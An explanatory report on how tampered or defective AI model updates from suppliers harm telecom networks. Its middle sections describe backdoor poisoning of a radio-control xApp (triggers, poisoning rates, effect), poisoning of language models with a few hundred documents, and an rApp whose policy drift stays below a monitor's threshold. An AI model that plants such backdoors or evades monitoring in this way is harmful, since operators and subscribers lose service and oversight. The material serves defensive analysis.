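# Compromised AI Model Updates from Suppliers to Telecom Operators

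## Which AI models operators run and how updates reach them

Telecom operators, the companies responsible for running telephone and data networks, use machine-learning models in more and more of their work. A machine-learning model is a calculation whose numbers, called weights, come from training on past examples. Operators use these models to forecast which parts of a network will fill up in the evening, choose which antenna should serve a phone, detect failing equipment, and sort customer complaints. They train some models themselves and get others from suppliers: equipment vendors, application developers, public model repositories, and companies that sell access to models running on their own computers.

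Here, a model update means any supplier change that can alter a model's outputs. This includes new weights and changes to how the software prepares inputs, to a threshold, to a prompt (the standing written instructions for a language model) or to the software that runs the model. An update can do harm because someone tampered with it or because it is faulty, and either way the operator's customers lose their calls.

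### The network and where the models sit

The radio access network, or RAN, consists of the base stations and the software that runs them. Each base station serves one or more cells, the areas its antennas cover. The core network connects to the RAN, checks subscribers' identities, sets up connections and forwards traffic. Management systems collect alarms and measurements from both networks and change their settings.

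In a handover, the network passes a phone to another cell because the phone has moved or its current cell is crowded. Traffic steering means choosing handovers to spread the load across cells. A traffic-steering model is the running example below.

In older networks, the steering algorithm typically ran inside the equipment vendor's base-station software, and the operator could set a performance target but had little say in how the base station met it (I, Xu et al., *Intelligence as a Founding Principle*, 2026). In 2018, AT&T, China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom, NTT DOCOMO and Orange founded the O-RAN Alliance to make these systems more open. Its design, O-RAN, connects parts from different suppliers through published interfaces, so one company's application can read measurements from another company's base station and request changes.

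Those applications run on a RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC), which comes in two kinds. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by speed and data. The near-real-time RIC runs loops of 10 milliseconds to 1 second on fresh radio measurements, and its applications are called xApps. The non-real-time RIC takes longer than 1 second, uses historical data from across the network, and hosts rApps. It is part of the Service Management and Orchestration system (SMO), which also installs applications.

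Traffic steering can use both an rApp and an xApp. The rApp analyzes trends across many cells and creates a policy, such as starting to move phones off a cell once it is 80% full. The policy goes to the near-real-time RIC over the A1 interface. An xApp there combines the policy with current measurements, selects a new cell for a particular phone and sends the base station a request to move it over the E2 interface.

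The core has its own analytics component, the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF), which gathers data from other core functions and can both train and run models, according to *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025), technical report TR 104 051 from the European standards body ETSI. The NWDAF can flag a phone that bounces between neighbouring cells, or one that seems to be taking part in an attack. Management analytics, a layer above, takes in the NWDAF's results along with alarms and performance records. Its output includes forecasts, probable causes of faults and sometimes recommended fixes. ETSI also lists models that predict hardware failures and language models that read trouble tickets and route them to the right team. These uses are anticipated in standards, which is weaker evidence than a live deployment. Fraud tools, which score calls and accounts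 for signs of abuse, belong to the operator's business side.

### Models that advise and models that act

How much damage a bad update can do depends first on whether the model advises or acts. A model advises if a person must do something before the network changes, and acts if its output changes the network automatically.

Ticket-routing and failure-prediction models mostly advise, while radio models increasingly make changes themselves. In July 2025 an rApp from an outside developer made changes on an operator's live production network for the first time, according to Ericsson's *AT&T deploys first third-party rApp on live production network* (2025). The operator, AT&T (2025), also stresses that extensive testing came first. Neither company said whether the rApp contained a machine-learning model, so the case shows only that an outside developer's software can now alter a large live network.

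Other deployments do involve models. *AI-RAN gets real* (Blackman, 2026) reported that the Australian operator Optus had seen gains on its live network with Ericsson's AI for link adaptation, which adjusts how densely a base station packs data as the signal changes. No engineer can approve these adjustments one at a time. *AI-RAN cases start to stack (Telco Diary)* (Blackman, 2026) described closed-loop systems at Rakuten Mobile and T-Mobile, which measure and adjust without waiting for a person, within limits that people set beforehand. Ericsson (2026) says its own AI for network optimisation produces more than 100 million model outputs a day across 11 million cells.

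Whether a model only gives advice or also changes the network depends partly on its settings. *Accelerating Autonomous Network Optimization*, an article by Amazon Web Services (AWS) about a service it runs with Ericsson, states that the service's rApps may change the radio network with or without human supervision. ETSI describes a similar arrangement for fault repair, in which a language model drafts the steps and other systems can apply them automatically if they consist only of configuration and code changes. An operator that classed a model as advisory when it bought it should therefore check which systems now use the model's output.

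### Four routes from supplier to network

**Inside a signed software package.** Suppose a developer retrains the traffic-steering model and builds the new weights into the xApp, along with everything the xApp needs to run. The developer then adds a digital signature, a cryptographic mark that shows whether anyone has altered the file since. *Understanding O-RAN* (2022) calls this image-based deployment. The package then goes through the stages that *Towards a Zero-Trust Supply-Chain Assurance Rubric for ORAN RIC Applications* (2026) uses to sort threats: the developer publishes it, the operator takes it in, it runs, and eventually an update or a rollback (a return to an earlier version) replaces it. Once the SMO has installed the xApp on the near-real-time RIC, the new weights can generate the next handover request.

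Here the operator holds a copy, sees a version number and chooses the installation date. It can insist on a trial period, and Ericsson (2026) describes Swisscom doing this with Ericsson's rApps before they go live on the commercial network. The drawback is that one release can bundle several changes. If release 4.2 contains a security fix and a retrained model, the operator cannot install one without the other, and the release note may mention only the fix.

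In file-based deployment, the model is delivered as a separate file and runs outside the application, on a machine that O-RAN documents call an inference host. One or more applications receive its output. The file can travel over the same A1 interface as the policies, according to *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026). *Efficient Self-Learning and Model Versioning for AI-native O-RAN Edge* (2026) outlines a process in which training jobs produce candidate versions, the candidates are validated, and an update manager coordinates the release of the versions that go into production. In its example, version 1.0 of one model serves the network while version 1.2 is still a candidate.

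This gives the operator finer control, since it can replace or withdraw the steering model without changing the xApp. It also makes changes harder to track. The xApp's version number and signature stay the same when the model file changes, and several applications that share the file may change their behaviour at once. 3GPP, the body that writes the mobile standards, partly addresses this problem. Its *AI/ML Management* explains that the management specifications allow a model and its descriptive data to be treated as one item, the "ML entity".

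Operators can download a ready-made model from a public repository, adapt it and deploy it. A language model for trouble tickets is more likely to come from this source than a steering model, because general-purpose language models are much easier to find than handover models. The closest counterpart in telecom standards is the "machine learning marketplace" in ITU (2020), a component that lets several parties exchange models and can be inside or outside the operator's own systems.

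An operator that downloads a public model can inspect the whole file, and nobody else can change the operator's copy. But the operator usually has no contract with the uploader, who therefore doesn't have to warn it of changes or describe the training data. A script that fetches a model by name alone may download a different file a month later. Suppliers can download public models too, so one may also reach an operator inside a supplier's signed package.

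**Hosted by the supplier.** A hosted model stays on the supplier's computers, and the operator's systems send it data and get answers back. Ericsson launched rApps in this form in February 2026, and the Brazilian operator Vivo was the first to try them in the field. They run in Amazon's cloud and connect to the operator's non-real-time RIC over R1, the interface that rApps use.

According to the AWS article, the operator keeps authority over the data that leaves its systems and governs every change the hosted rApp proposes. Its platform can refuse, for example, a steering policy that would empty a cell at rush hour. But the article also advertises continuous updates by the supplier as a benefit, and it describes no step at which the operator approves a new model version. The service also draws on general-purpose language models through another Amazon product, so a relevant change could start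 with a company the operator has no dealings with. Some providers of hosted models let customers stay on a fixed version for a while. Without such an arrangement, the operator can detect an update only by monitoring the model's answers for changes.

### Models on the phone

Phones, which the operator does not own, can also run models that help with radio tasks. ETSI examines how these models might reach the phones.

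A network's control plane carries signalling, the messages that register a phone or arrange a handover, while its user plane carries the data subscribers send and receive. If a model is sent over the control plane, the operator's existing signalling security protects it against eavesdropping, alteration and replay, and the operator keeps control of the transfer. However, models can be large, and a big transfer could leave too little capacity for signalling.

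The user plane can carry large files. A third party can use it to send a phone an end-to-end encrypted model, which the operator carries as ordinary data and cannot inspect. ETSI gives the example of a model that optimises handovers. If the model comes from a party outside the operator's control and handovers become slow or fail, "it is the serving operator that will be blamed", even if the traffic-steering xApp in the network is working perfectly.

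In ETSI's hybrid scheme, the phone and the network first use the control plane to help them agree on cryptographic keys. The home operator, the operator currently serving the phone and the model's owner share this arrangement. The protected model then travels over the user plane, and the phone verifies it before use. The operator can therefore help decide whether a delivery goes ahead, but it cannot tell from this process how the model will behave.

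### Why a model update is harder to review than a code update

When a programmer changes ordinary software, a colleague can compare the old and new source code line by line and ask what each altered line is for. Operators can seldom do this with suppliers' products, which often arrive in compiled form, so they rely on the supplier's engineers to do it. Even those engineers cannot review a model's weights this way, because the weights are a long list of numbers, none of which has a stated purpose. A comparison tool can show that numbers differ, but not what effect the difference has.

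A simplified steering model illustrates the problem. It scores each candidate cell by multiplying signal strength by one weight and free capacity by another, then adding the two, and it picks the cell with the highest score. Cell A has a strong signal but is busy (signal 0.9, free capacity 0.2), while cell B has a weaker signal and is mostly empty (signal 0.6, free capacity 0.7).

| Weights (signal, free capacity) | Score of A | Score of B | Cell picked |
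|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.4, 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.66 | B |
| One sign reversed: 0.4, −0.6 | 0.24 | −0.18 | A |
| Both doubled: 0.8, 1.2 | 0.96 | 1.32 | B |

The size of a change to the model file does not indicate how much the network will change. Reversing one sign, which can mean altering a single bit in the file, produces a model that favours crowded cells. Doubling both weights alters every number in the model but never changes which cell it chooses.

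Anyone can work this out on paper for a model with two weights, but real models may have thousands or billions. The effect of each weight depends on the others and on the input, so a change may be noticeable only in rare conditions. In *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks*, Katsis, Karim and Bertino (2025) therefore treat supplied models as opaque and look instead to evidence such as training records and benchmark datasets.

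### Compromised, defective and silent updates

A compromised update is one that someone has deliberately altered to cause harm, either at the supplier or on the way to the operator. ETSI describes a case in which an attacker poisons the training of a load-balancing model so that a specific trigger makes it overload chosen cells. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the model may steer traffic well until the trigger appears.

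A defective update causes harm through error, with no attacker. For example, a new release might leave the steering model's weights unchanged but divide free capacity by 100 because a developer mistook fractions for percentages. Free capacity then barely affects the scores, so cell A scores about 0.36 and cell B about 0.24, and the model steers phones to cell A, the busy cell.

A silent change is an update that the operator was not told about. For example, a provider might replace the language model behind a hosted ticket assistant overnight, and by morning the assistant is sending reports of dropped calls to the billing team. A silent change can be malicious, mistaken or beneficial.

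An engineer in the control room who finds cell A overloaded at six in the evening may not be able to tell whether the cause is an attack, a unit conversion error or an unannounced change. The first step is to establish which model is running. I and colleagues explicitly assign this task to the operator after any update or rollback in which the model, its host and the radio equipment come from different suppliers.

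## How a malicious update gets in and what it can do

To change how a supplied model behaves, an attacker has to gain access to its training data, the code that trains or runs it, its weights, or the machines and accounts that handle them. Most of these belong to the supplier or to the supplier's own suppliers. The operator then unknowingly completes the attack by installing the release.

### Where an attacker can get in

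The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) lists six supply chain threats (labelled SC) and four model poisoning threats (labelled MP) that directly concern supplied models.

| Entry | What the attacker does | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| T-AIML-SC-01 | Corrupts the training data | High |
| T-AIML-SC-02 | Puts malicious code or logic into the model during training or deployment | Medium |
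| T-AIML-SC-03 | Plants code that stays dormant until a trigger arrives | Medium |
| T-AIML-SC-04 | Tampers with the processors that run the model | Medium |
| T-AIML-SC-05 | Abuses an interface for deploying or maintaining models | Medium |
| T-AIML-SC-06 | Exploits flaws or backdoors in outside software libraries | Medium |
| T-AIML-MP-01 | Edits the weights file of a trained model | High |
| T-AIML-MP-02 | Alters the code that turns inputs into predictions | High |
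| T-AIML-MP-03 | Alters the training code | High |
| T-AIML-MP-04 | Inserts a trigger into the model, or sends bad changes to a model that several parties train together | Medium |

All ten attacks are rated High for severity. Their overall ratings differ only because the document rates the likelihood of some as Medium and others as Low, usually because the attack needs "sophistication" or "high sophistication". That is weak support, and the ratings are sometimes inconsistent. For example, inserting bad samples into training data also appears elsewhere in the document, rated High in one place and Medium in another. The list is more useful for seeing what can go wrong than for deciding what to defend against first.

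The traffic-steering model passes all of these openings on its way to the near-real-time RIC. The developer may itself be the attacker, or may employ one. A malicious developer can use almost any entry in the table and then sign the package with its own valid key. The signature then correctly identifies the sender but does not show whether the contents are safe.

An honest supplier can deliver a malicious update without knowing it if attackers have broken into its build system, the machines that turn source code and training data into a finished release. Attackers did this to the software company SolarWinds in 2020, and its customers installed the result as a routine update. When the update arrives, the operator cannot tell whether the supplier is dishonest or has a compromised build system, though the difference shows later, when the operator asks the supplier for help.

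An attacker may be able to poison the training data without access to the supplier's machines if the supplier trains on data that outsiders publish or contribute to. Engineers also often adapt an existing model to a new job, which is called transfer learning, and whatever the original model learned from bad data can carry over into the new one. The O-RAN ALLIANCE gives this second route a separate entry and rates it High.

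A finished model is a file that is stored on servers and sent over networks. An attacker with write permission to the weights file needs nothing else to alter the model (MP-01). The risk is greatest in file-based deployment, where the xApp's signature does not cover the model.

Even after installation, an attacker can swap the approved steering model for another by gaining control of the platform interface that engineers use to deploy, adjust and replace models (SC-05). If the model is hosted, this interface belongs to the supplier, and the operator usually cannot see who has used it.

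The O-RAN specifications still left these openings when the O-RAN ALLIANCE completed this version of its threat model in December 2024. According to the threat model, the alliance had secured the interfaces between components but had not yet specified protection for training data, trained models or their predictions, and no testing framework existed for rApps. Katsis and colleagues also find gaps in the guidance on how operators buy and onboard outside applications and models and limit their permissions.

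The ten entries describe techniques but not who would use them. *Mapping the rApp Attack Surface* (Riggio, 2026) identifies five classes of adversary for the non-real-time RIC. A malicious vendor and an attacker inside a vendor's build pipeline both exploit trust that the operator has already granted. Their attacks proceed even when every access check works as designed, so Riggio relies instead on supply-chain checks and monitoring of the rApp's behaviour. Two other classes enter from outside the applications, one through the software environment that runs them, which is addressed by isolating applications from each other, and one through the administrators' interfaces, which is addressed by strictly controlling each request.

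The remaining class is an ordinary rApp with no malicious intent behind it but wider permissions than its job requires. Riggio argues that monitoring cannot reliably catch such an rApp, because it has permission to read everything it reads, and that the only remedy is to grant fewer permissions. An update can start using permissions that the old release held but never needed, and it may look harmless because it asks for no new ones.

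### Three carriers of harm

However a malicious update gets in, its harmful part is code, edited weights or behavior the model learned. A check that finds one of these can easily miss the others.

Some model file formats, of which Python's pickle is the best known, can hold program instructions as well as numbers, and a computer runs those instructions when it opens the file. A laboratory that opens a malicious file to test it therefore runs the attacker's code before the model has made any predictions. Formats that hold only numbers remove this risk, but they do not stop an attacker from tampering with the numbers themselves.

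Edited weights are weights that someone has changed after training finished. As the two-weight steering model showed, reversing the sign of one weight can be enough to change a model's behavior. The operator can detect an edit by comparing the file with a trustworthy record of the original, but only if the edit came after the supplier made that record. If an attacker changes the weights before the supplier signs them, the record will match the edited file and the comparison won't reveal the change.

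An attacker creates a learned backdoor by changing the training data, or the scores the model receives during training, so that the model learns to connect a trigger with the attacker's preferred response. The resulting file contains no foreign code and is not edited after training, so its signature is valid and a scan for malicious code finds nothing. The operator has to probe the model's behaviour to find the backdoor.

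The O-RAN list does not clearly separate malicious code from learned backdoors. Entry SC-03 has "backdoor" in its title but describes malicious code that waits for a trigger, while the closest match for a learned backdoor is MP-04. An operator that relied on SC-03's title could buy a code scanner and wrongly believe it had dealt with learned backdoors too.

The carriers also differ in what they can do. Bad weights, whether edited or learned, can act only through the model's outputs, so a poisoned steering model can send phones to the wrong cell but cannot copy a database. Malicious code can do whatever the application around it has permission to do. In Riggio's hypothetical example, an operator runs twelve rApps from eight vendors and has given one of them, an energy-saving application, access to load and handover records for the entire network. Six months later, an outsider exploits a flaw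 to run code inside that rApp. The platform already sends the rApp new records every minute, so the intruder forwards copies without increasing the number of requests.

That intruder got in through a flaw in installed software rather than through an update, but code that arrived inside a model file would have the same permissions. In Riggio's story, the intruder also reached neighbouring rApps because the operator had left default credentials in place and had not restricted traffic between applications.

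### A backdoor in a radio-control model

In *How to Poison an xApp*, Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025) built a learned backdoor and ran it on Colosseum, a testbed where real radios exchange signals through emulated radio conditions. The backdoor targeted an xApp that divides a base station's capacity among three slices, each a share of the network that the operator reserves for one kind of traffic or customer. The slices served mobile broadband, machines that send little data, and traffic that cannot tolerate delay. The xApp could divide the base station's 50 resource blocks, its units of radio capacity, in 21 ways.

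The xApp's model used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and learns to favour those that score well. The reward rose with the share of requested capacity that users received. The model was trained offline on 73 hours of measurements from seven base stations on the same testbed.

The researchers gave the attacker full control of training, as a malicious supplier would have. In a fraction of the training observations, the attacker inserted a trigger (a particular combination of network measurements) and changed the reward. This was intended to teach the model to give the broadband slice three resource blocks, the smallest allocation available, whenever the trigger appeared.

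They tried two published methods. TrojDRL changes the reward by a fixed amount. SleeperNets adjusts the rewards after a training episode ends, based on what happened in it. The table gives the share of triggers that produced the attacker's chosen action. Ranges cover two different sets of trigger measurements.

| Observations poisoned | TrojDRL | SleeperNets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 1% | 0.3–0.5% | 90–91% |
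| 10% | 0.4% | 91–92% |
| 25% | 0.3–0.4% | 1–2% |

TrojDRL failed at every poisoning rate. SleeperNets worked about nine times in ten, but only at middle rates, and it collapsed at 25%. Lacava and colleagues offer two explanations for the collapse and do not claim to know which is right. The model may have learned to ignore measurements that no longer matched their rewards, or the false rewards may have dominated training so much that the model always chose the attacker's action, even without the trigger. Nobody would deploy a model that did this, because it would starve broadband users from the start.

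Even a 1% poisoning rate is worrying for a defender. A reviewer who drew 100 observations at random from such a dataset would have about a 63% chance of drawing at least one poisoned observation, but would still have to recognise it. Two sets of triggers worked equally well. One used values within the normal range that did not occur in the data, and the other used negative numbers for quantities that cannot be negative, such as throughput. An xApp that rejects impossible inputs would block the negative numbers but not the plausible values, so knowledge of radio networks helps an attacker hide even though it did not raise the success rate.

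The researchers then installed a poisoned xApp on a working near-real-time RIC in the testbed, with one phone downloading data. For about 20 seconds the xApp allocated capacity according to demand. When the trigger arrived, the broadband slice fell from about 30 resource blocks to 3, and the phone's throughput dropped by 87% on average. Throughput recovered briefly when a trigger failed, which happened roughly one time in ten. The paper's abstract calls this an average "network performance degradation of 87%", which is too broad because the figure describes only one phone in the slice under attack.

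The attack also requires someone to put the trigger into the model's inputs. In the paper's scenarios, the attacker does this by tampering with the measurements that a base station sends over the E2 interface, or with the database from which xApps on the same controller read their inputs. A supplier with no access to the network beyond the poisoned model might never be able to activate it, although a second malicious xApp on the same controller could. The researchers also removed a component that compresses the inputs before they reach the model, to make the effect of the poison easier to study, so a product that kept this component might respond differently.

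The result still weakens the O-RAN ALLIANCE's rating of triggered backdoors as unlikely, which is based on the high sophistication they demand. Lacava and colleagues built theirs by extending attack software that was already public, and they released their own framework too, so the skill required is falling for anyone who controls the training.

### Poisoned text in language models

The language model in the assistant that sorts trouble tickets probably learned from text on the open web, where anyone, including an attacker, can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) measured how much malicious text an attacker would need to poison a model. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

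The team trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch and mixed in documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. On this evidence, the extra clean text gave no protection. Very large models would be very hard to poison if an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data.

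Gibberish is a simple behaviour and is obvious once it starts. The experiment does not show that 250 documents would be enough to teach a more complicated backdoor, such as one that quietly sends one customer's fault reports to the wrong team. Leading commercial models also have far more than 13 billion weights, and they go through further training that might weaken a backdoor. The 250 documents are not comparable to the 1% in the xApp experiment, because the xApp model learned by collecting rewards rather than by predicting text.

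The team saw a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. This may be the more practical concern for operators, because an operator or supplier that fine-tunes a ticket assistant on past complaints trains it on text written by customers, and anyone with an account can file a complaint.

### A harmful policy that passes the interface's checks

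An attacker can do damage without a sophisticated model if downstream systems accept whatever an application sends them. Riggio works through such a scenario, which he calls illustrative and which did not happen to a real operator.

A mid-sized operator buys an rApp from a vendor with a good record. The rApp monitors the performance of each slice and writes A1 policies that divide resources between business and consumer customers. Before installing it, the operator checks the package description and runs basic functional tests, but does not analyse the code or observe the rApp in an isolated environment. Months earlier, someone had broken into the vendor's build system and added a malicious component. The functional tests miss it because it stays dormant for a set period after deployment and then acts only under certain network loads.

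Once active, the rApp begins to favour consumer traffic over the operator's most profitable business slice. It moves in small steps, each of which could be a reasonable response to conditions that day. In Riggio's example one policy lowers the slice's priority level from 8 to 6 and cuts its guaranteed download rate by 25%. (He treats the lower number as a lower priority. 3GPP's own priority levels run the other way, with the lowest number served first, so anyone who searches policy logs for such a change should find out which convention applies.)

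In the O-RAN Software Community's open-source platform, which Riggio examined, the policy passes the A1 policy service's checks. The service confirms that the required fields are present and that each value is within its permitted range, but it does not compare the values with what the same rApp usually sends or with the state of the network. Creating a policy and changing one use the same command, so the operator cannot audit changes separately. The near-real-time RIC then carries out the policy without checking it, relying on the platform above to have done so.

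Suppose a network slice's guaranteed rate can be set anywhere from 0 to 100 megabits per second, and the rApp cuts it from 40 to 30. Both values are allowed, so only someone who knew that this slice normally gets 40, and that nothing in the network had changed, would have reason to object.

Over several weeks, the business customers notice slower connections at peak hours. The operations centre blames seasonal growth and starts a capacity review. This misdiagnosis is the most believable part of the scenario, because nothing has raised a security alarm and the base stations and xApps are all working as instructed.

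Riggio used an emulated platform to test whether monitoring policies would catch an rApp that skewed its policy values by up to 20% of their permitted range. He compared its policies with those of a benign rApp using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of values have the same distribution and grows as their distributions differ. He set the alarm threshold at 0.10, which benign policies exceeded less than 1% of the time.

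In Riggio's tests, a 5% skew scored below 0.05 however many policies he examined. A 10% skew scored 0.09 over 50 policies, just under the alarm threshold, and 0.31 over 200, well above it. At 15% and above, every test scored over 0.5. The 10% result contradicts his claim that skews below about 12% are undetectable however long one watches. Together, the results suggest that small manipulation stays hidden but moderate manipulation shows up with enough history. At one policy per second, 200 policies take a little over three minutes to collect. The hypothetical cut from 40 to 30 is 10% of the permitted range, so whether it is detected depends on the length of the record.

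The measure scores each setting separately and averages the results, so, as Riggio acknowledges, it could miss an attacker who kept every setting within its usual distribution and changed only the combinations. The scenario's gradual drift is also hard to detect, because a monitor that keeps updating its baseline from recent policies will slowly come to treat the manipulation as normal, unless the operator has kept a record from before the change.

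### How severe is a compromised rApp?

Riggio argues that official assessments underrate these risks. He criticises the *Open RAN Security Report* (2023) by the Quad, a partnership of Australia, India, Japan and the United States. He says it rates rApps and the non-real-time RIC as only medium severity, on the grounds that they optimise the network and their failure would degrade service without critical effects.

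The report does give that medium rating for that reason, but it is one of four scores that determine the overall risk. It measures the effect on a single subscriber's session. The others measure how much of the network a compromise could affect, how exposed the component is, and how much an attacker would gain from it. An rApp scores high on reach and on value to an attacker, and low on exposure because it runs in a secure data centre. Quad combines the scores and rates a malicious rApp as a High risk, along with an rApp that has an altered model or poisoned training data. Riggio's view of the overall risk is therefore much closer to the report's than he suggests.

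The effect on individual subscribers remains in dispute, and Riggio's evidence for it is weaker than his conclusion. His slice scenario does not include the self-reinforcing harm he says it demonstrates, in which the platform's own optimisation model learns from the bad results and continues to perform poorly after the malicious policy is gone. Elsewhere in the article he describes this mechanism as a possibility, and neither of his experiments tests it. It is plausible, and it would matter a great deal, because removing the bad rApp would then not restore the network.

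His other argument concerns privacy. In a second experiment, an rApp with broad access to network data reconstructed what he calls a user mobility signature in 4.7 hours on average. With moderate access it took 14.3 hours, and with minimal access it failed within a day. The comparison makes a good case for narrow permissions. However, the signature is a table of handover success rates for each cell and hour. It describes how cells behave, so recovering it falls far short of tracking a person.

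A better objection to the medium score concerns xApps. Quad rates a malicious xApp, and one with a poisoned or altered model, as Medium overall, partly because it assumes that optimisation software will not cause anything as serious as a dropped session. But if a traffic-steering xApp sends a phone to a cell that it can barely hear, the call may well drop. The 87% loss in the Colosseum test was not a dropped session, but it might seem like one to a customer on a video call. Another passage in the report partly supports this objection, saying that the impact of compromised xApps and rApps could be medium to high because the specifications don't define what these applications do.

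An operator can avoid most of this argument by rating each application by what it can change. An rApp that only draws charts should not get the same score as an xApp that orders handovers, regardless of their categories.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

None of the attacks described so far took place on a commercial network. Lacava and colleagues used a testbed, Souly and colleagues trained their own models, and Riggio combined invented scenarios with an emulated platform. These studies show that certain attacks can work, but they do not measure how often anyone attempts them.

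Public records of software flaws don't settle the question either. Riggio matched his threats against the CVE list, the standard catalogue of known vulnerabilities. He found relevant entries for build systems and for the general-purpose software on which rApps run, but no rApp-specific entries for manipulating policies or stealing network data. He attributes the gap to researchers having studied rApps far less than the near-real-time RIC. He may be right, but the entries would also be missing if rApps had no such flaws.

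However, attackers have reached places that models and their software come from. *Can we recognize the attacks AI learns next?* (Nandlall, 2026) discusses an intrusion by AI agents at Hugging Face, a public model repository. An operator that uses the repository mainly needs to know whether any stored model changed, since intruders may take data or credentials without changing any model. An operator that recorded each file's digital fingerprint when downloading it can at least check whether the repository now offers a different file under the same name.

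The compromise of LiteLLM belongs under SC-06, the entry for outside libraries. LiteLLM is a software package that lets a program call language models from many providers through one interface. It contains no weights, so tampering with it changes the code around a model but not the model itself. If an operator's ticket assistant depends on LiteLLM, the tampered code can still read the customer reports sent to the model and the access keys to which usage is billed, and it can rewrite the model's answers.

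## How a faulty update causes harm without an attacker

A supplier can build an update honestly, test it carefully and still break a customer's network. The operator's network contains cells, data and other companies' software that the supplier's laboratory did not have, and any of these may make the update go wrong.

### A model trained on someone else's network

The simplified steering model scores each cell by adding 0.4 times its signal to 0.6 times its free capacity. Suppose the supplier trained it in a dense city, where every cell within reach had a signal of at least 0.5. Favouring empty cells was safe there, because any of them could hold a call.

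The operator then installs the model in a farming region. A phone there can use a nearby cell (signal 0.7, free capacity 0.4) or a distant one (signal 0.15, free capacity 0.95). The model scores the nearby cell 0.52 and the distant one 0.63, so it moves the phone to the distant cell, where the signal is so weak that the call may drop.

No amount of data from the city could have taught the model that free capacity is worthless when the signal is too weak. An update can also introduce this fault into a model that has worked for years. If a supplier wins a large city customer and retrains the model on that customer's data, the weights may shift to suit that customer. If the test data come from the same city, the supplier's test scores will go up.

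### Inputs in the wrong order

A model typically receives its inputs as a row of numbers in an agreed order and scale. If an update swaps two of them, the model still produces an answer, which is sometimes right. In the earlier example, cell A had signal 0.9 and free capacity 0.2, and cell B had signal 0.6 and free capacity 0.7. With the two inputs swapped, A scores 0.62 and B scores 0.64, so the model still correctly picks B, and a test using only this pair would pass. But if A's free capacity rises to 0.3, the swapped model scores A at 0.66 and picks it, while the correct model still picks B. Checking that each input lies between 0 and 1 would not reveal the error either. The unit mistake described earlier, which divided free capacity by 100, is the same kind of error.

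A well-documented case of this mismatch occurred at CrowdStrike, a security company whose Falcon sensor runs on customers' Windows computers. The faulty file contained rules for spotting attacks, which the company keeps separate from the sensor's AI models, so this was not a model update.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch between the 21 inputs that a new rule type defined and the 20 that the sensor's code supplied. The early rules had a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the 21st position, so the sensor did not try to read the missing value. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required it. The sensor tried to read past the end of its input list, which crashed Windows. The Hacker News (2024) reported that the crash affected millions of devices worldwide. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of sensors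 were online.

Several checks could have prevented this. CrowdStrike's build tools did not compare the two counts, and the sensor did not check the length of the list before reading it. The 12 automated test cases all used the wildcard. A validator examined the new rules, but it was also written for 21 inputs. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the rule type with one test rule but did not test each later rule on the software customers used. It also did not release the file in stages. It has since given customers more control over where and when these files are installed.

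Operators can take two warnings from this. Earlier rules of the same type had worked in the field, but none of them had used the 21st input, so their success did not show that a rule using it would be safe. And a validator is weak protection if its designers relied on the same wrong specification as everyone else. An operator might also find a fault harder to notice than CrowdStrike's customers did, because a steering model with swapped inputs keeps running and giving plausible answers instead of crashing.

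### Scores that cross an old threshold

Suppose a fraud model scores calls from 0 to 1, and the operator's system blocks any call that scores above 0.90. The supplier retrains the model, and the new version is more confident, so a call that used to score 0.80 now scores 0.90. The ranking of calls from least to most suspicious has not changed, so any accuracy measure based on that ranking gives the same result.

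After the update, the blocking system stops every call that would previously have scored above 0.80. If the operator carries a million calls a day, and 0.2% of them used to score above 0.90 and another 0.8% between 0.80 and 0.90, the number of blocked calls rises from 2,000 to 10,000 a day.

A shift in the other direction is harder to notice. If a model that predicts equipment failures becomes less confident, its warnings no longer reach the threshold for opening a repair ticket, and the lack of tickets makes the equipment look healthy. Resetting a threshold takes minutes, but finding all of them may take much longer, because the supplier may not know they exist and the engineer who chose them may have left.

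### Controllers that undo each other's work

Two applications can each work properly and still make the network unstable together. Suppose cells A and B cover the same area, and the phones they serve need a total of 90% of one cell's capacity. An energy-saving rApp from one supplier puts B to sleep when B's load falls below 20%, and wakes it when A's load rises above 80%. A steering xApp from another supplier splits the phones evenly, so each cell runs at 45% load and both stay awake.

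An update to the xApp then keeps phones on A, which has the stronger signal, until A is 75% full. B now carries only 15%, so the rApp puts it to sleep. B's phones move to A, which rises to 90%, so the rApp wakes B again. The xApp moves the excess phones back to B, leaving A at 75% and B at 15%, and the cycle restarts. Every cycle forces the same phones through two handovers, each of which could drop a call.

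Neither supplier would see this cycle in a laboratory that contained only its own product. The operator could easily blame the wrong supplier, because switching off the rApp would end the cycle even though the rApp had not changed.

### Systems that learn from their own output

Operators and suppliers retrain models on records from the live network, which the models' earlier decisions have shaped. Suppose a model predicts that 100 radio units are about to fail, and engineers replace all of them in time. If the records show only whether each unit failed, all 100 predictions look like false alarms. The next version may learn that the warning signs are harmless and stop predicting these failures, so they return. To avoid this, the operator has to record what the engineers did as well as what happened to the equipment.

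Similarly, a steering model that learns to avoid a cell with broken hardware sends few phones there after the repair, so it collects little evidence that the cell has recovered. This kind of loop is the basis for Riggio's suggestion that an optimisation model could keep performing poorly after a malicious policy is gone.

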